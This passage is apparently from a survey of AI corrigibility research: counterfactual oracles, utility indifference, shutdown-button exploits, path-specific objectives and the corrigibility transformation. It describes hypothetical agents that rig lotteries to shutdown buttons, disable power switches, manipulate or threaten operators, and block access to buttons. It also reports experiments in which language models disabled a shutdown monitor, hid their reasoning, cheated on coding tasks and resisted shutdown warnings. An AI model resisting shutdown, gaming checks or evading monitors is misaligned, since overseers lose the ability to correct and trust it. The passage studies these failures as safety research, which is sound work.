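where I_E is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it did not, and S is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for stating the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the answer 6 has an average score of −4, while the answer 4 has an average score of −8.

The reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading them to release it. It can only maximize its score when the answer is erased, so the best answer is E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. As with the thermodynamic miracles, E can be rare without changing which answer is best, because the oracle cannot influence the probability of E. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer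 and one where nobody does, and the reward depends only on the second.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies. Company number i makes a profit of 26 − i if nobody sees a forecast. If the oracle's forecast becomes public, investors and customers react, and the profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased answers. Its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones.

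When a company would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the trained oracle forecasts 6. Once people read this, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. For a published forecast o to come true, it must satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5. An oracle scored on published forecasts would tend towards 10.5, which would be accurate partly because publishing it had raised the profit by 75%. The experiment confirms that the training rule targets the intended quantity. It doesn't test safety, because a network this small, reporting only one number, had no way to manipulate anyone.

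The design does not depend on rewards. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) showed that a system that predicts its next observation can do the same job if it makes each prediction on the assumption that nobody will see it.

### Limits of the oracle

The guarantee holds only if the automatic scorer is impossible to manipulate and has something to measure. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to carry out the treatment even after an erasure, or the oracle has no reason to answer well.

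Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that the scorer could be very simple. The oracle's answer would sit in isolated storage until the true value was known, and a program would then compute the distance between the two. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected that the scorer is still a physical machine that the oracle could in principle tamper with. The designers would therefore still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Dai thought the risk was much smaller than with ordinary reward training. Christiano added that the usual training method would not push a system towards tampering, and that the worry was about inner alignment, the problem of whether training produces a system that pursues what its trainers measured.

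Dai came to think this problem was harder than he had supposed. Two systems, one trying to match the true value and the other trying to get a good reading from the scorer, behave identically until one of them has a chance to cheat. Even the first might try to change the true value to fit its answer. Training would have to produce a system that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome, which Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent. This is probably the most serious objection, because the formula describes what the oracle is rewarded for, and the safety argument holds only if the oracle's goal is exactly that.

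Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that after an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle. If they did so for the company above, the second oracle would forecast a profit of 6, and publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. The first oracle is scored against that profit, so it should forecast about 7.8. If people are willing to ask a third time, the first forecast rises to about 8.9, and with enough repetitions it approaches 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design was meant to avoid.

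In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen in practice because people who want an answer will ask again in other words. They add that two companies could each run a counterfactual oracle on the same question. If one answer is erased, the other is still public, so each oracle predicts a world where people have read its rival's forecast, and the only stable pair of answers is again self-confirming. A comment under Dai's post implies that the owners could partly fix this by sharing one random device that erases all the answers together, but competitors would have to cooperate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is pessimistic for a similar reason: a model may predict that other predictors are modelling it even if nobody looks at its own output.

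Finally, the answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. This is an advantage for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, a forecast of a danger ought to prove false once people act on it. It is a defect for the company's investors. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone reading the answer already knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false.

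Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence people, since that is why people consult one. He worries that several answers may be self-confirming. A start-up might have a 10% chance of success if the oracle announces 10%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%, so an oracle that picks between them is deciding the founder's future. He proposes that the oracle report a range determined by a rule set in advance. Under suitable conditions, the range runs from the outcome without any forecast to the self-confirming value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

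Another response keeps the counterfactual answer and adds a check on what happens when people read it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a second copy of the system estimates whether revealing the answer would do harm, without altering the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep a similar check but do not use erasures. They train their predictor on a fixed dataset, so the effects of its published answers never feed back into its training. The predictor may then forecast those effects like any other event.

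## What goes wrong, and what has been repaired?

An agent whose goal ignores a channel plans for something other than what it expects to happen. This mismatch causes most of the known faults.

### The lottery exploit

The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, which Armstrong wrote with Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, adapts his correction to an ordinary shutdown button. If somebody presses the button, the agent switches from its normal utility function u to a shutdown function, and a correction makes up the difference. The corrected value of an action a works out as

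E[u | unpressed; a],

which is the amount of u the agent can expect from a, given that the button stays unpressed.

Armstrong's original event X was random and outside the agent's control, whereas an agent can influence a button press. In 2014 Fallenstein showed how an agent could exploit this. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning and is worth 100 if it wins and 1 if it loses. Its expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. The agent buys the ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The button now stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the formula values the plan at 100. The agent would choose this plan over a guaranteed 99, although the plan has a 99% chance of ending in a losing ticket and a shutdown.

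The exploit is known as an "infinite improbability drive" because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen by arranging a shutdown if the event doesn't happen. The agent could do this without a lottery by frightening its operators into pressing the button after every setback, so that an unpressed button would mean all had gone well. Fallenstein found no such exploit against the original design, as long as the agent cannot influence X, but had no proof that none exists.

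Three years after Armstrong wrote *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a commenter turned the exploit on his fixed weights. According to the commenter, the device makes a great outcome almost certain both given a press and given no press. This isn't quite right, since a press means that the ticket has lost. But the exploit still works. If w is the fixed weight on a press, and the ticket is worth the same whether or not the agent shuts down, the plan scores

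100(1 − w) + 1·w = 100 − 99w.

The score is 50.5 when w is 1/2. It falls to its true value, 1.99, only when w is 0.99, the real chance that the device will press the button.

Intervening on the button blocks the exploit. Setting it to "unpressed" from outside gives no evidence about the ticket, which still has a 1% chance of winning, so the plan scores 1.99 whatever the weights are. This protects Taylor and Olah's rule, and it also protects Armstrong's if do(B=b) replaces conditioning on b.

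Stratification is safe for another reason. In *Simplified explanation of stratification*, Armstrong considers an AI that buys a ticket and then writes u on the sheet if it wins and v if it loses. The AI's score depends on which goal the sheet would have named if the AI had done nothing, and the draw doesn't affect that. The AI therefore uses the ticket's ordinary chance of winning when it evaluates either goal, and gains nothing by tying the sheet to the draw.

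### Warning signs that the agent ignores

Intervention also discards evidence that the designers might want the agent to use. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, somebody presses a button if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 6 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 4 if it isn't, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The obvious policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which earns 5 on average.

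Under Taylor and Olah's rule, the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to a button press even after it has seen the coin, because setting the button from outside cuts the link between the coin and the button. A paperclip then scores 3 and a staple scores 2, so the agent always makes paperclips and actually earns 3.

One reply was that the agent is following the rule, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore effects through the button. That is a fair description of the formula, but the agent could use the coin without influencing the button. The designers presumably want an agent that responds to signs of a coming press but does nothing to cause or prevent it. People may reach for a button before they press it, and an agent that noticed could start winding down its work safely. The agent in *stop buttons and causal graphs* would ignore the approaching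 hand and switch off only when it saw the press.

### Bad bets and failed buttons

Taylor described two more faults in 2016, using the hidden mechanism that occasionally jams the button or pushes it down. A three-sided die X controls the mechanism. It shows a with a small probability ε, b with the same probability, and otherwise a blank. On a, the mechanism stops the button from going down. On b, it pushes the button down, and on a blank it does nothing. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is

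U = q·[X = a]·U_a + (1 − q)·[X = b]·U_b,

where each square bracket equals 1 if the die shows that side and 0 if it does not. The weight q on an unpressed button is 1 − w in the earlier formula, so it can again yield either a variant of utility indifference or Taylor and Olah's rule.

The agent has no reason to touch the button, because touching it makes no difference on the only rolls that count. But on those rolls, the button's state is also unrelated to what people want, so the agent makes bad bets.

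Suppose ε is 1% and q is 1/2, and a ticket pays 1 if the button ends up in a state the operators did not want. On a blank, the operators get what they want, so the ticket pays only if the die shows a when they want to press or b when they do not. Its expected payout is therefore 0.01. But on the rolls that count in the agent's calculation, the die alone sets the button, and half the time the result is not what the operators wanted. If money is worth the same under both goals, the agent will pay up to 0.5 for the ticket.

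An agent with Armstrong's 2010 correction also makes bad bets. It would agree to give up everything it owns if the explosives go off, in return for a penny if they don't, because the correction compensates it for whatever it loses in an explosion.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that a better formula cannot remove the problem entirely. The proof concerns two conditions. An agent bets sensibly if, between two actions that make an event equally likely, it prefers the one with the higher expected utility. It is indifferent to the event if it prefers one action to another whenever the first does better both when the event happens and when it doesn't, even if the first makes the lower-utility case more likely.

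In the example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can bet on the winner but should not care who wins. A courier carries the bet to one of the countries, where he will probably persuade the king to surrender. He charges 0.1 to deliver a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
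|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, a sensible bettor backs Southland. But whoever wins, that bet pays 0.1 more if the courier takes it to Southland instead, so an indifferent agent sends him there. Once he is going to Southland, a sensible bettor backs Northland, and an indifferent agent then sends him to Northland with that bet to save the fee. Now that he is going to Northland, a sensible bettor backs Southland again. An agent that meets both conditions therefore has circular preferences.

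A commenter doubted that designers should want sensible betting in this sense. An AI with the goal of raising human intelligence could run careful studies, or release a virus that makes people cleverer and also makes them love the AI. The chance of a shutdown might be close to zero either way. Since the virus works faster, a sensible bettor would release it. So it may be better to give up some sensible bets than to give up indifference, provided the designers know which bets the agent will get wrong.

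The other fault Taylor identified is more dangerous, because it concerns what people do when the button fails. Suppose the agent can make ten paperclips if left alone. There is a 30% chance that the operators will want to press the button, and if it jams they will cut the power before the agent has made any. When the die shows a, the agent expects seven paperclips. If it gives up one paperclip to disable the power switch, or to manipulate the operators into not using it, it expects nine. It therefore does so, and because it cannot see the die, it does so even when the button works. The designers could tell people not to intervene if the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic.

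Christiano had raised a similar objection in 2015, when Armstrong proposed building counterfactuals on random events. Christiano wrote that if a button that should work 99.999999% of the time does nothing, people will probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. An agent that plans for that case is therefore planning for how people act when they panic.

He also warned that conditioning on a very rare event can produce strange beliefs. Suppose the event has a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening in the ordinary way. The agent also gives a one-in-a-billion chance to some bizarre theory, such as that it is living in a simulation, under which the event happens half the time. Given the event, the bizarre theory is 500 times as likely as the ordinary explanation. So Christiano preferred to condition on events that are reasonably likely. This suits an oracle, because when an answer is erased,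 people only lose that answer. It is harder with a shutdown button, because making the event more likely makes the button fail more often.

### Influence without a motive

Even if the agent plans sensibly, the designers still have to specify where the channel begins and ends. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* shows how difficult this can be. His agent chooses its actions in an imagined "planning world" and then carries them out in the real one. People can change the agent's reward function through an input terminal, but in the planning world nothing typed there changes the current function. An agent that makes paperclips therefore gains nothing by typing in a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step.

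This makes the agent indifferent to the terminal's signal, but the agent could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a nearer supply of scrap. His stop button has a similar weakness. The agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, but it might threaten people until they help it make paperclips. The threat would be more convincing if they could not reach the button, so the agent might block their way to it first.

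In 2021, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a further problem with designs that replace a variable with the value it would have had without the agent's influence. In their example, a video game chooses opponents for new players to sell weapons. It can match a newcomer with an expert who carries an expensive mace. The newcomer loses, overrates the mace and buys one. To remove the motive for such matches, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

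But the match also teaches the player how to use a mace. In all the system's data, the new skill and the new opinion appear together, so the system could attribute the purchases to either. If it attributes them to the skill, holding the opinion fixed changes none of its predictions, and it keeps promoting maces. The system also has to imagine a player with the new skill and the old opinion, and such a player may be very unusual. If the only one is an artist who likes the look of the mace, the system would plan for everyone as if they were that artist.

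Holtman replied that the method does weaken manipulation, even if it does not prevent all influence. In his example, a website suggests five posts in a row, and a reader who declines one leaves. The reader accepts each cat post with probability 50%. The reader has only a 40% chance of accepting the first panda post, but one who accepts it becomes a panda enthusiast and accepts all the rest. Five panda posts therefore average 2 clicks, while five cat posts average about 0.97. A system that ignores its effect on the reader's opinions calculates an average of only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the site would change them whichever posts it chose.

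### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize Taylor and Olah's rule to many time steps. They divide the world into ordinary variables and "delicate" ones, such as a user's political beliefs, for which it is hard to write a good reward and which are easy to manipulate. Let Z stand for the delicate variables, and let ā be a default action. Up to a constant, the agent scores an action a by

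E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where Z_ā is the value Z would have taken if the agent had chosen ā. The action can affect everything else, but its score includes no benefit from changing Z. Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted policy or predicting how Z normally changes, or they can simply hold Z at its present value.

In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate, and holds it at its present value, takes the long path. This agent doesn't push the person on purpose, but if it does so by accident, because the experimenters make it act at random 10% of the time, it then takes the short path.

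Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks to recommend articles to ten types of simulated user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Treating the users' preferences as delicate made them drift more slowly, with similar accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed by behaviour that isn't aimed at them. Designers also have to draw the right causal diagram and decide what counts as delicate. Over more than one time step, they cannot estimate the required effects from experiments alone, and need a simulator or further assumptions.

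Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, classify Taylor's rule as a path-specific objective and call it "causal indifference". They think it improves on utility indifference because the agent prepares for a shutdown instruction and avoids building helpers that would refuse one. But the agent has no reason to keep people properly informed. For example, a chatbot following this rule would not try to stop its user from leaving, but would not volunteer facts that might make the user want to leave.

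### Corrigible goals in 2025 and 2026

People still rediscover utility indifference. In one recent version, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when she presses it, he gets an extra £10 to compensate. Bob therefore has no reason to interfere with the button, but he also has no reason to prepare for it, so he won't take a route even one minute longer to stay close to both places. Armstrong's 2010 design has the same problem.

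Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a newer approach. "Corrigible" describes an agent that has no incentive to avoid changes to its goal, including shutdown, when they come through designated channels. Hudson first lets the agent refuse any such change at no cost, so that it has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one. The agent then gets the reward

Q(a, refuse) + δ·[accept],

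where Q(a, refuse) is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking action a and refusing changes, and δ is a small bonus. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 and making a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 8. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, which beats both refusing and making the detour. The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action and does not look beyond it, so it has no reason to protect its future goals.

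Agents trained this way in a simple grid world usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by standard methods almost never did in the shutdown task. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When told in the prompt that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, since the transformation changes only how a model treats shutdown and not the rest of its goal.

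These models only read a description of the goal, so the result partly measures how well they follow instructions. Hudson leaves training language models on the goal to future work and notes that an agent might still prevent shutdown as a side effect. Taylor's problem with failed buttons may also remain. In the grid world, the agent is supposed to disable a shutdown signal that does not come through a designated channel. If the designers forgot to designate the power switch, the agent could have a reason to disable the switch too.

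The systems trained in these path-specific and corrigibility experiments are small networks in simulations. *MONA* (2025) presents a related training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, but not for what happens later. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to control the current reward.

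Other researchers have moved away from indifference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks goals in strict order and puts the agent's task last, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh the safety goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses utilities in which some things outweigh any amount of others, and treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still calls building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction an unsolved problem.

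In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether such designs are worthwhile, since he thinks technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. He also finds the evidence for the danger weak. In one test of thirteen models, the three most capable kept working through a shutdown warning between 88% and 95% of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. If the proof carries over to real systems, Hudson's design would avoid much of the performance loss, because it loses none until somebody asks for a change.
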